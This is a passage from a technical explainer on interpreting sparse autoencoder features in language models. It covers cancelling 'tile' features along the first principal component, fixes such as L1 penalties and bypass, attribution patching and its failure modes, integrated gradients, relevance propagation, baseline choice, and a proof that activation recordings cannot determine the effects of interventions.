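Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v_1$. If both features have an activation of 100, their sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly $100\,v_1$. The reconstruction is perfect, and a TopK autoencoder is not penalised for the extra activation as long as it stays within its limit of 64 features. Another training run could use a different sideways direction or a different angle and reconstruct the input just as well.

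Ablating one of the two features breaks the cancellation. The reconstruction loses 50 along $v_1$ and is left with an error of 87 along $u$, which the later layers would not normally receive. The damage makes the feature look essential, even though $u$ was chosen arbitrarily. Ablating both features removes the PC1 signal but leaves no error along $u$.

Real autoencoders do this with between 38 and 106 features per model, about 1% of the model's active features. The paper calls these features tiles. Almost none of the tiles recurred between runs, but the few features that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run.

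Two measurements support the cancellation account. First, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature's contribution, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the badly affected models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. Second, they ablated features together. In GPT-2, ablating the top 50 features one at a time raised the loss by a total of 4.83, but ablating 455 features that lean towards PC1 all at once, including most of the top 50, raised it by only 2.39.

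### Penalising large activations or removing PC1

In the two-feature example, the activations add up to 200, whereas a single feature along $v_1$ would need an activation of only 100. More generally, if the features are at an angle $\theta$ to PC1, their activations must add up to $1/\cos\theta$ times the length of the signal. A penalty on the sum of activations should therefore make training favour the direct solution.

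Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2. The share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In every model they compared, 95–100% of the top 50 recurred in ordinary ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but fewer recurred with TopK and a version of JumpReLU in the models that PC1 dominated. The L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, thus also discourages cancellation between features.

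In GPT-2, the penalty raised the number of features leaning moderately towards PC1 from 65 to about 1,300, so it didn't simply replace the tiles with one feature. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred between runs. The penalty also has to be moderate. In Pythia-1.4B, a small penalty solved the problem with almost no downside, but one a hundred times larger left only about 8 features active per token and more than doubled the reconstruction error outside PC1.

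A more direct fix, which the paper calls bypass, is to take PC1 out before training. With $x$ measured from its average, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct

$$x - (v_1\cdot x)\,v_1,$$

and the missing component goes back in before the result enters the next layer. Across the models with unstable rankings, this raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved reconstruction outside PC1 in every model, by 33.9% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the others. Part of the reason is that ordinary autoencoders were using about 63 of their 64 active features on PC1 at tokens with massive activations. In Qwen, running the model on the autoencoder's output did 44% less damage to its predictions after the change.

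Bypass requires training a new autoencoder and storing one extra number per token. For an existing autoencoder, Delisle and Tan suggest omitting features that align with PC1 from the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of the active features and worked about as well as bypass, with 77.5–96% of the remaining top 50 recurring. However, ablating the new top features had much smaller effects. In GPT-2, the average effect fell from 0.097 to 0.013, which suggests that most of the original effects came from broken cancellation.

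The new rankings were more useful, but in some models only slightly. In one test, the researchers picked up to five features from each top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". Neither features from the original rankings nor randomly chosen ones ever succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Leaving out the features that lean towards PC1 raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively. On a version of the task with Mary and John, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 12% in GPT-2 but by no more than about two percentage points in the other models. A feature can therefore matter for predicting Wikipedia text and recur in every training run, yet be of little use for a particular task.

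### Ablation, gradients and activation size

These rankings use ablation effects on general text, not maximum activations, so they do not directly test the maximum. They show that a more careful measure of importance can also favour features that exist because of one very large signal.

Delisle and Tan's results suggest that the tiles are unusually active features, although they don't report the tiles' maximum activations. When comparing training methods, they ranked only the 1,500 features with the highest mean squared activation. Qwen's autoencoder had about 5,100 active features, yet only 6% of the top 50 recurred. The unstable features must therefore have been among the more active ones.

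When decoder directions have length one, the activations at a token must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. In Qwen, the paper's threshold for a large token is a vector length of about 2,850. If 64 features reconstruct such a vector, their activations must average at least 44, ignoring the autoencoder's constant offset and its small reconstruction error. The average must be higher if the features partly cancel one another. Tiles would probably also rank high by maximum activation, because their peak tokens are among those with massive activations.

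Delisle and Tan's experiment comes closer to ranking by activation. They trained crosscoders, autoencoders that reconstruct two sets of model vectors at once, and ranked the features by how much removing each one increased the squared error. Only 3–4% of the top 50 features recurred, but 83–93% did after bypass.

Ranking features by gradient doesn't avoid the instability. The gradient ranking in the table sums the absolute values of each feature's attribution to the loss over all tokens. It was about as unstable as ablation in the worst-affected models and considerably less stable in Llama and Gemma. In Gemma 2 9B, only 16% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 92% for ablation. Bypass raised the gradient figure only to 46.5%, so PC1 can't fully explain the instability in that model.

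The results depend more on what replaces the activation. Replacing it with its average was no better than replacing it with zero. But when zeros were left alone and each positive activation was replaced with another positive value from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. This is presumably because a tile has similar activations at most tokens with massive activations, so the swap changes little and preserves the cancellation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred with the same method. Leaving the first token out of the evaluation also helps in some models, though PC1 still dominates the remaining tokens in Qwen.

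### Training for effects on the output

Removing PC1 deals with one large signal, but squared error still favours the largest remaining signals. A more general approach is to change the training objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) argues that ordinary training may waste much of an autoencoder's capacity on features that do little to explain the model's behaviour. Its end-to-end method runs the rest of the model on the reconstruction. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the resulting output probabilities differ from the original ones, plus a sparsity penalty.

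For a small reconstruction error $e$, this divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,\big(e\cdot\nabla \log p_k(x)\big)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to token $k$. Squared error counts an error equally in every direction, whereas this formula counts it according to how much it changes the model's predictions. In the earlier example with signals of size 10 and 1, an end-to-end autoencoder would have no reason to represent the larger one, because the output doesn't depend on it.

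End-to-end training is expected to produce an autoencoder that preserves the model's predictions with fewer features, both in total and at each token. It requires more computation because every training step has to run the later layers forwards and backwards. The reconstruction may also produce the right output through different computations, by passing unfamiliar vectors through the later layers. A second version in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* therefore also penalises squared error in all later layers. This keeps the model's internal processing closer to the original but brings back some of the preference for large signals.

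Gradient-informed autoencoders, also from 2024, still train on squared error but use gradients to help choose which features stay active at each token. An ordinary TopK autoencoder would keep a feature with an activation of 10 over one with an activation of 2. If the output is a hundred times as sensitive to the second feature, taking the gradient into account can reverse that choice. Computing the gradients requires a backward pass through the model during training.

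Some later methods use the word "importance" without measuring effects on the output. Li and Ren (2025), in *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, multiply a feature's average activation by the gradient of the reconstruction loss, then randomly switch off features with low scores during training. They aim to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature such as "elephant" activates in place of a general one such as "starts with E". On Gemma 2 2B, their autoencoder had an absorption score of 0.007, compared with 0.140 for a TopK autoencoder. But it used an average of 3,280 active features per token, against 40 for TopK. That is more than the 2,304 numbers in the model's vector, so the description is hardly sparse. Because the sparsity levels differ so much, the comparison can't show how much the importance score helped.

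*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) changes which vectors the autoencoder learns from. For each token, it scores the vector at each layer by multiplying it by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, then selects the layer with the highest score. A single autoencoder learns to reconstruct the selected vectors, whichever layer they come from. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, replacing the selected vectors with their reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 compared with the unmodified model. An ordinary TopK autoencoder raised the loss by 0.10.

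It would be surprising if an imperfect copy really worked better than the original. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the autoencoder filtering out parts of the vector that don't help with the prediction, and they support this with interventions and a fine-tuning experiment. However, their main experiments use the actual next token to choose the layer where the reconstruction is inserted, even when testing the trained autoencoder. The vector itself comes from the model's normal processing of the preceding text, but a choice among nine layers could in principle convey enough information to lower the loss by up to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, far more than the reported improvement. The comparison is unfair because the unmodified model gets no such help.

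The method can still be useful for analysing text whose next token is already known, and Zeng and colleagues report that it produces more interpretable features with less duplication. However, it needs a backward pass for every text, even after training. Gradients determine the layer, but the autoencoder still learns by minimising a rescaled squared error, so training favours the larger signals within each selected vector.

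## How attribution scores a feature for one task

Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a chosen output by multiplying the feature's activation on the task's prompts by the slope of the output along the feature's decoder direction. The feature's maximum activation doesn't measure either of these quantities.

### The calculation

The formula comes from attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* as a shortcut for an experiment called activation patching. Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one internal value with its value from the other prompt, and measure how far the answer moves from one name towards the other. This is slower than attribution patching because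 every replacement needs its own run.

Nanda's shortcut treats the model as locally linear, so it approximates the effect of replacing a value as the change in that value times the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for replacing every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

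For autoencoder features, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose an output contrast $F$, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Run the model on a prompt and record every feature's activation at every token. Then run one backward pass to get the gradient of $F$ with respect to the residual stream at each token.
3. Take the dot product of the gradient with the feature's decoder direction, which gives the slope of $F$ along that feature.
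4. Multiply the slope by the feature's activation minus a baseline $r_i$, the activation in whatever situation serves as the comparison.
5. Add up the results over the tokens of the prompt and average over prompts.

With $N$ prompts, and $x_{p,t}$ for the residual stream at token $t$ of prompt $p$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\big(f_i(x_{p,t}) - r_i\big)\; d_i\cdot\nabla_{x_{p,t}}F .$$

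Templeton and colleagues set the baseline to zero, so their scores estimate the effect of switching a feature off at one token. A positive attribution means the feature raised $F$, and removing it should lower $F$ by about the same amount. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.

Subtracting one logit from another removes the effect of anything that raises both equally. In Nanda's example, the parts of the model that predict a name of some kind should raise the logits for John and Mary about equally, so their effects cancel. Templeton and colleagues sometimes subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary instead, which would keep those effects.

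The last step, combining scores across tokens and prompts, can be done in different ways. When the prompts share a template, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) scores a feature separately at each token position and averages only over prompts. When they don't, it also sums the scores over tokens. Averaging can hide a feature that adds 1 to $F$ on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, since its mean is zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging absolute values, which loses the direction of the effect.

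Marks and colleagues write the model's vector as the reconstruction plus the error term, $\hat{x} + e$, and use standard software to compute the gradient for each activation. The error has to stay fixed during this computation. If the software treats $e$ as $x - \hat{x}$ and lets it vary, any change a feature makes to the reconstruction is cancelled by an opposite change in the error, so every feature's gradient is exactly zero.

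### Four invented features

Suppose that the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and that $F$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Here are four invented features at the last token, with a baseline of zero:

| Feature | Global maximum | Task activation | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-page code | 60 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Noun after "the" | 40 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
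| Plural subject | 8 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Singular noun just before the verb | 7 | 5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

The table lists the features by global maximum, which puts the two that matter most for the verb at the bottom. Ranking by task activation moves the web-page feature from first to last, because it barely fires on this prompt. But the feature for nouns after "the" now comes first, well ahead of the plural-subject feature, although it hardly affects the choice between "are" and "is". Ranking by the size of the attribution puts the plural-subject feature first, followed by the features for singular nouns, nouns after "the" and web-page code.

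The singular-noun feature has a negative attribution because "cabinet" pushes the model towards "is". Sorting the features from highest to lowest score would put it last, even though removing it should change $F$ more than removing either of the first two in the table. Researchers looking for everything that affects an answer therefore usually sort by absolute value.

The slope measures how much $F$ would change per unit of a feature's activation, not how much the feature contributed. A hypothetical fifth feature, which responds to lists of several people, has a slope of 0.50. It is off in this prompt, so its attribution is zero and it can't help explain the model's answer. But steering it with a strength of 4 should raise $F$ by about 2, more than any feature in the table contributed. The noun feature has a very small slope but is active enough to contribute 0.30.

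### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Templeton and colleagues' main demonstration of attribution on Claude 3 Sonnet used the prompt *Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is*. To answer, the model has to connect Bryant to California and California to Sacramento. They estimated each feature's effect on the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals. They also ablated every active feature to check the estimates.

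The five features with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a slightly different order. They would have been hard to find by activation, since the Lakers feature was the 70th most active across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions.

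Attribution also agreed with ablation on the top two features for the earlier prompt about John, who wants to be alone. Over the two prompts, the correlation with the ablation effect was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation. A straight-line fit on attribution therefore accounts for about 66% of the variation in ablation effects, and one on activation for about 1%.

Attribution might simply find every feature the model associates with Kobe Bryant. To check this, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer starts with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivals, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if attribution scores depend on the question as well as its subject.

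Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other choices of contrast token, attribution and ablation could both pick out features about trivia questions or geography in general, perhaps because these features lead the model to name a city at all. On some other prompts, the top features mostly described the input or the output and showed no intermediate steps. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer, the only one they studied.

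The experiment compares attribution with activation on the prompt, not with the global maximum. The results would be the same even if the Lakers feature had one of the highest maxima in the autoencoder. The maximum probably wouldn't do better than activation on the prompt, since it contains no information about the prompt, but Templeton and colleagues didn't test it. They also used only two prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a broader comparison across four models.

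### From a ranking to a circuit

A high attribution for one feature doesn't show whether the top features together are enough to produce the behaviour. Marks and colleagues tested this in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs (an MLP is the part of a layer that contains its neurons). They kept every feature whose average attribution exceeded a threshold and estimated the links between features in a similar way. They call the result a sparse feature circuit.

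To evaluate a circuit $C$, they mean-ablated everything outside it and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F(M)$ is the score of the full model and $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything mean-ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. On sentences that test subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 items accounted for most of the model's performance. A circuit of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

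These circuits can include error terms as well as features. An error term gets an attribution like anything else, because with a linear estimate the total splits up exactly:

$$x\cdot\nabla F = b_{\text{dec}}\cdot\nabla F + \sum_i f_i\,d_i\cdot\nabla F + e\cdot\nabla F .$$

Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits' performance, so the features alone were far from a complete explanation. The comparison with neurons also depends on where the neurons are measured. Marks and colleagues used the MLP's output, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that using the activations inside the MLP made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a different attribution method, about 200 of those neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

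Marks and colleagues also used attribution to repair a classifier meant to predict people's professions from their biographies. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers found the features that affected the classifier's decisions, and a person picked out the ones unrelated to profession. Ablating those features raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% and reduced how often the classifier's answers matched the subject's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%. At least some of the features with high attributions must therefore have been doing what their labels suggested.

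### Where the straight line fails

Attribution treats the slope as constant between the current activation and the baseline. Suppose the output depends on a feature's activation $a$ through $F = \tanh(a)$, a curve that rises steeply from zero and levels off near 1. At $a = 3$ the slope is $1 - \tanh^2(3) \approx 0.0099$, so the attribution is $3 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.03$. Ablating the feature lowers $F$ from 0.995 to 0. Attribution underestimates this effect more than thirtyfold because the curve is nearly flat where the gradient is measured, a problem called saturation.

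Attribution can also overestimate a feature's effect. If $F = \text{ReLU}(a - 2)$, the slope at $a = 3$ is 1 and the attribution is 3, but ablation lowers $F$ only from 1 to 0. The estimate applies the slope of 1 all the way down to $a = 0$, but $F$ is constant below $a = 2$.

Saturation is common in attention. Each head uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores do almost nothing, though a large change could shift the head's attention to a different token. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many components that attribution patching ranked far too low for this reason. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly after each replacement and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. This requires less compute than two extra forward passes.

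Kramár and colleagues also found that attribution can miss components whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises $F$ by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.5. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 5% too large, it becomes −9.975 and the estimated total falls to 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. They therefore repeat the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the results.

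These problems seem to affect single features less than large components. Nanda found the approximation good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for the whole residual stream, where a replacement changes much more at once. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for autoencoder features on 30 inputs and found the estimates generally accurate, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too low.

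Attribution fails completely for some choices of $F$, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after ablation. This divergence is zero for the unchanged model and can't be negative, so the unchanged model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every feature therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever its real effect. For this reason, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports using another measure to pick the 100 features with the highest attributions, then ablating each one to find its effect on the divergence.

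Gradient estimates can also fail to predict how one feature affects the features of the next layer's autoencoder. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models. Ablating one feature changed which features made the top $K$ in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. A feature that enters the top $K$ jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value, but the usual gradient estimate holds the selection fixed, so it predicts no change for that feature. Li's alternative adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selects the top $K$ again. In one pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

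When Li put the improved activations back into the model, however, they predicted its choice of verb form less accurately than the usual estimate did. Features entering and leaving the top $K$ made the reconstructed vector change more than the model's own vector did. These jumps come from the autoencoder's selection rule, which the language model lacks. An attribution from a feature directly to the output avoids this problem because it doesn't pass through a second autoencoder.

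Attribution and ablation can also disagree for reasons other than approximation error. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when another head stops working. Ablating the main head therefore has little effect, but the linear estimate of its effect may still be large. Nanda regards this as arguably an advantage of attribution, since the head does matter when the model runs normally.

Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend using attribution as a filter. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token, too many to test individually. Researchers can rank them by attribution and run the real intervention only on the highest-ranked ones. They waste one test on a feature that attribution overrates, but they may never test one that it underrates. To estimate how much they have missed, Kramár et al. patch random groups of low-ranked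 components and check whether the output changes.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to explain predictions in terms of pixels or words, deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points. It moves the activation gradually from the baseline to its actual value and averages the slopes along the way:

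$$\text{IG}_i = (f_i - r_i)\int_0^1 s_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $s_i(\alpha)$ is the slope when the activation has covered a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance. For $\tanh$, with a baseline of 0 and an activation of 3, the integral gives exactly 0.995.

Researchers approximate the integral using a few points. Marks and colleagues use ten, starting at the baseline and stopping one step short of the actual value. For $\tanh$, the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7, and they give an estimate of 1.14. This is 15% too high because the points include the steep start of the curve but not the flat end, though it is still far closer to the true value than 0.03. Marks and colleagues found that the method significantly improved their estimates for early layers.

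If only one feature moves along the path, integrated gradients recovers its ablation effect, but ablating the feature directly would take less computation. The method saves time when all the features in a layer move together, because each backward pass then computes the gradients for all of them. The scores then add up to the total change in $F$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, but they no longer equal the effects of ablating the features one at a time.

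Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which $F$ is the smaller of two activations, $\min(a_1, a_2)$, with $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 3$ and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to $a_1$ and nothing to $a_2$, because $a_1$ is always smaller along the straight path. Ablating either feature lowers $F$ from 1 to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 1. A third method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the features on, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring their own method's answer to the third method's seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that path methods reduce saturation but still depend on the baseline and the path.

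The method of Marks and colleagues becomes slower in deeper models because each layer needs its own path. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024) avoid this by blending the two prompts at the input and letting the change carry through every later layer. They found that five steps were enough. Blending also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable, since its gradient isn't zero at the blended inputs. They scored connections between heads and MLPs on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution, though circuits built from real interventions were sometimes more faithful.

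### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, in which it replaces the gradient of each nonlinear step with a simpler coefficient. Many language models use the function $\text{GELU}(a) = a\,\Phi(a)$ in their MLPs, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The true gradient includes the effect of $\Phi(a)$ changing with $a$. Relevance propagation treats $\Phi(a)$ as a constant, so the input's score is $a \times \Phi(a)$, which is exactly how much the output would fall if $a$ dropped to zero. Similarly, for $\tanh(3)$, dividing the output by the input gives a coefficient of $0.995/3 \approx 0.33$, and multiplying by 3 gives back 0.995.

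*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines such rules with attribution patching. On 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, its estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

Those figures are for whole MLP outputs, and the advantage is much less clear for autoencoder features. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, using one backward pass instead of ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found a slight improvement for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs but none for those trained on the residual stream.

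Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation in principle, because two networks whose outputs match on every input can receive different scores. For example, suppose a model multiplies 0.5 by 4 to get 2. Under the rules that Arora and colleagues use, if 0.5 is an attention weight and 4 is the value it multiplies, the weight counts as a constant and the value gets the full score of 2. If the same multiplication happens in an MLP gate, each number gets a score of 1.

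Freezing the attention weights also means that a feature gets no credit for changing where a head attends. In GPT-2 Small, for example, information about the repeated name in a later head's queries helps the head avoid that name and attend to the other. This information would get a score of zero through that head, although ablating it changes the answer.

### What the baseline changes

Every one of these methods needs a baseline, and changing it can reorder the features even when the activations and slopes stay the same. Take the prompt about the keys again, but use each feature's activation on "The key on the cabinet" as its baseline. The table leaves out the web-page feature and adds one for singular subjects:

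| Feature | Activation with "keys" | Activation with "key" | Slope | Attribution, zero baseline | Attribution, "key" baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after "the" | 30 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Plural subject | 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Singular noun just before the verb | 5 | 5 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Singular subject | 0 | 6 | −0.30 | 0 | 1.80 |

The feature for "cabinet" ranked second but now scores zero because both prompts contain the word. It still pushes the model towards "is", but it can't explain why the two prompts get different answers. The singular-subject feature scored zero but now ties for first place, even though it is off in the prompt with "keys". Its absence helps to explain the answer, and attribution with a zero baseline can't show that.

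A second prompt therefore helps isolate one step of a computation, but not find the steps that both prompts share. As Nanda points out, comparing two sentences about John and Mary can't show how the model recognises that it should look for a name. Similarly, if the baseline for the Kobe Bryant prompt came from a question about the capital of another player's state, the capitals feature would probably score much lower, because both questions need it.

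Often there is no natural second prompt, so the usual baseline is zero or the feature's average activation. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that zero-ablation can push a model outside its normal range and break it even when the ablated part is unimportant. This risk is smaller for a single sparse feature, which is off on most text. It is more serious for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which may pass through states where every feature in a layer is nearly off.

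The average is more suitable for a feature that is nearly always on, but it can make a large contribution look small. If the feature in the $\tanh$ example has an average activation of 2, replacing its activation of 3 with the average lowers $F$ by only 0.03, compared with 0.995 for switching it off. Both are exact changes in $F$, so a better gradient estimate would not remove the difference.

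## Why activation data cannot settle the effect of an intervention

Many methods for finding features don't use the backward pass that attribution needs. Researchers record activations on many prompts, usually along with the model's outputs, and look for features whose activations rise and fall with some behaviour. They then steer or ablate those features. Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such recordings generally can't determine what the intervention will do, however researchers analyse them.

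### Two models with the same recordings

Suppose that a model's vector has two coordinates, which are equal on every prompt tested, such as (1, 1) and (3, 3), and that the output is the second coordinate, $F(x) = x_2$. A linear probe fitted to predict the output from the first coordinate has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate.

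More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. A second model whose output is $x_1$ would give identical outputs on all of these prompts, and in that model the push really would raise the output by 1. In fact, every model of the form

$$F_t(x) = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_2$$

fits the recordings perfectly, and the effect of the push is $t$, which could be 0, 1 or −50.

The general proof works the same way. Let $V$ contain every direction that can be built from differences between recorded vectors, which in the example is the diagonal line. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any recorded vector $x^*$, and define

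$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x^*).$$

If $x$ is a recorded vector, then $x - x^*$ lies in $V$, so the extra term is zero and the two models give the same output. But their gradients differ by $\zeta$ everywhere. If an intervention changes the vector by $\bar u$ on average, its average effect differs between the two models by $\zeta\cdot\bar u$. Unless $\bar u$ lies in $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to make this difference any number, so the recordings can't show whether the intervention raises or lowers the output on average.

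Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, had used a similar argument to show that a company could manipulate gradient explanations of its classifier. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. It then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. Adding $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score changes nothing for any real applicant, because the bracket is always zero. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, so the gradient makes gender look unimportant. Guo and colleagues extend the argument from a classifier's inputs to edits inside a model. (Identification also fails in the other direction, since Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*,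 found that many different steering vectors produce nearly the same behaviour.)

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the layers after the edit are a fixed, smooth function of the residual stream. It also assumes that the edit is added to the stream without changing the autoencoder's error term, and that the recorded outcome is the model's output, possibly rescaled or with random noise. These conditions are mild and hold for the models that Guo and colleagues tested.

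The proof also assumes, more debatably, that if $F$ is a possible model, then $F$ plus any linear function is possible too. Training may make many of these alternatives implausible. For example, most of them would be ruled out if someone showed that trained models are always unaffected by directions that never appear in their activations on ordinary text. Activation statistics may therefore still predict an intervention's effect well in practice, but the proof shows that the recordings can't guarantee this without a further assumption about the model.

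The proof also requires the intervention to change the activations in some direction outside $V$. If the recorded vectors varied in every direction, $V$ would be the whole space and the proof wouldn't apply. In the experiments described below, the researchers compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions, while even GPT-2's activation vectors have 768. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. Vectors recorded from a large text collection would vary in many more directions, and Guo and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

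Any statistic computed from the recordings, such as a correlation, a difference between averages, a probe coefficient or a maximum, has the same value for $F$ and $F_\zeta$. A simpler argument applies to the maximum and doesn't depend on how much text one searches. The layers before the autoencoder determine $M_i$, and the layers after it determine how the activation affects the output. A feature that raises the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" must lower the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" by the same amount, and it may have no effect on the choice between "Sacramento" and "Albany", but its maximum activation is the same in all three cases.

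### Three reasons a probe can be wrong

A feature's maximum activation doesn't predict a particular change in the output, so it can't be checked directly against the effect of an intervention. A probe predicts a change equal to its slope times the average change in its input, so Guo and colleagues use probes to represent evidence from recordings. For a single feature, rescaling either its correlation with the output or the difference in its average activation between two groups gives the same slope.

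If $P$ is the probe's prediction and $A$ is the attribution, the gap between them splits exactly into three parts:

$$P - A = \text{curvature} + \text{omitted variables} - \text{varying edits}.$$

The researchers give a small example of each. The last column of this table adds the actual average change in the output, which follows from the formula for $F$:

| Source of the gap | Recorded activations | Output $F$ | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
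|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 and 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal coordinates | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying edit | 0 and 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the probe fits a straight line through the two recorded points and gets a slope of 1. The curve $x^3$ is flat in the middle but has a slope of 3 at both points, so the line underestimates how sensitive the model is at those points. In the second row, the example with equal coordinates, the probe attributes the second coordinate's effect to the first, much as a study might attribute the effects of cigarettes to the coffee people drink with them.

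The third row is for ablation, where the size of the edit varies by prompt. Ablation changes nothing on the first prompt, where the feature is already off, and lowers the feature's activation by 2 on the second. The model is also more sensitive to the feature on the second prompt, with a slope of 1 instead of 0. The attribution multiplies the edit by the slope on each prompt and then averages the results, which gives −1. The probe uses the average edit of −1 and a single slope of 0.5.

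But in this case the probe gives the correct effect for full ablation, while the attribution is twice as large as it should be. The recordings include the state that ablation produces, so the line between the two points gives the correct answer. The gradient overshoots because the slope decreases as the activation falls to zero. Recordings can be better than a gradient when they include the relevant comparison, but we can't tell from the recordings alone whether they do.

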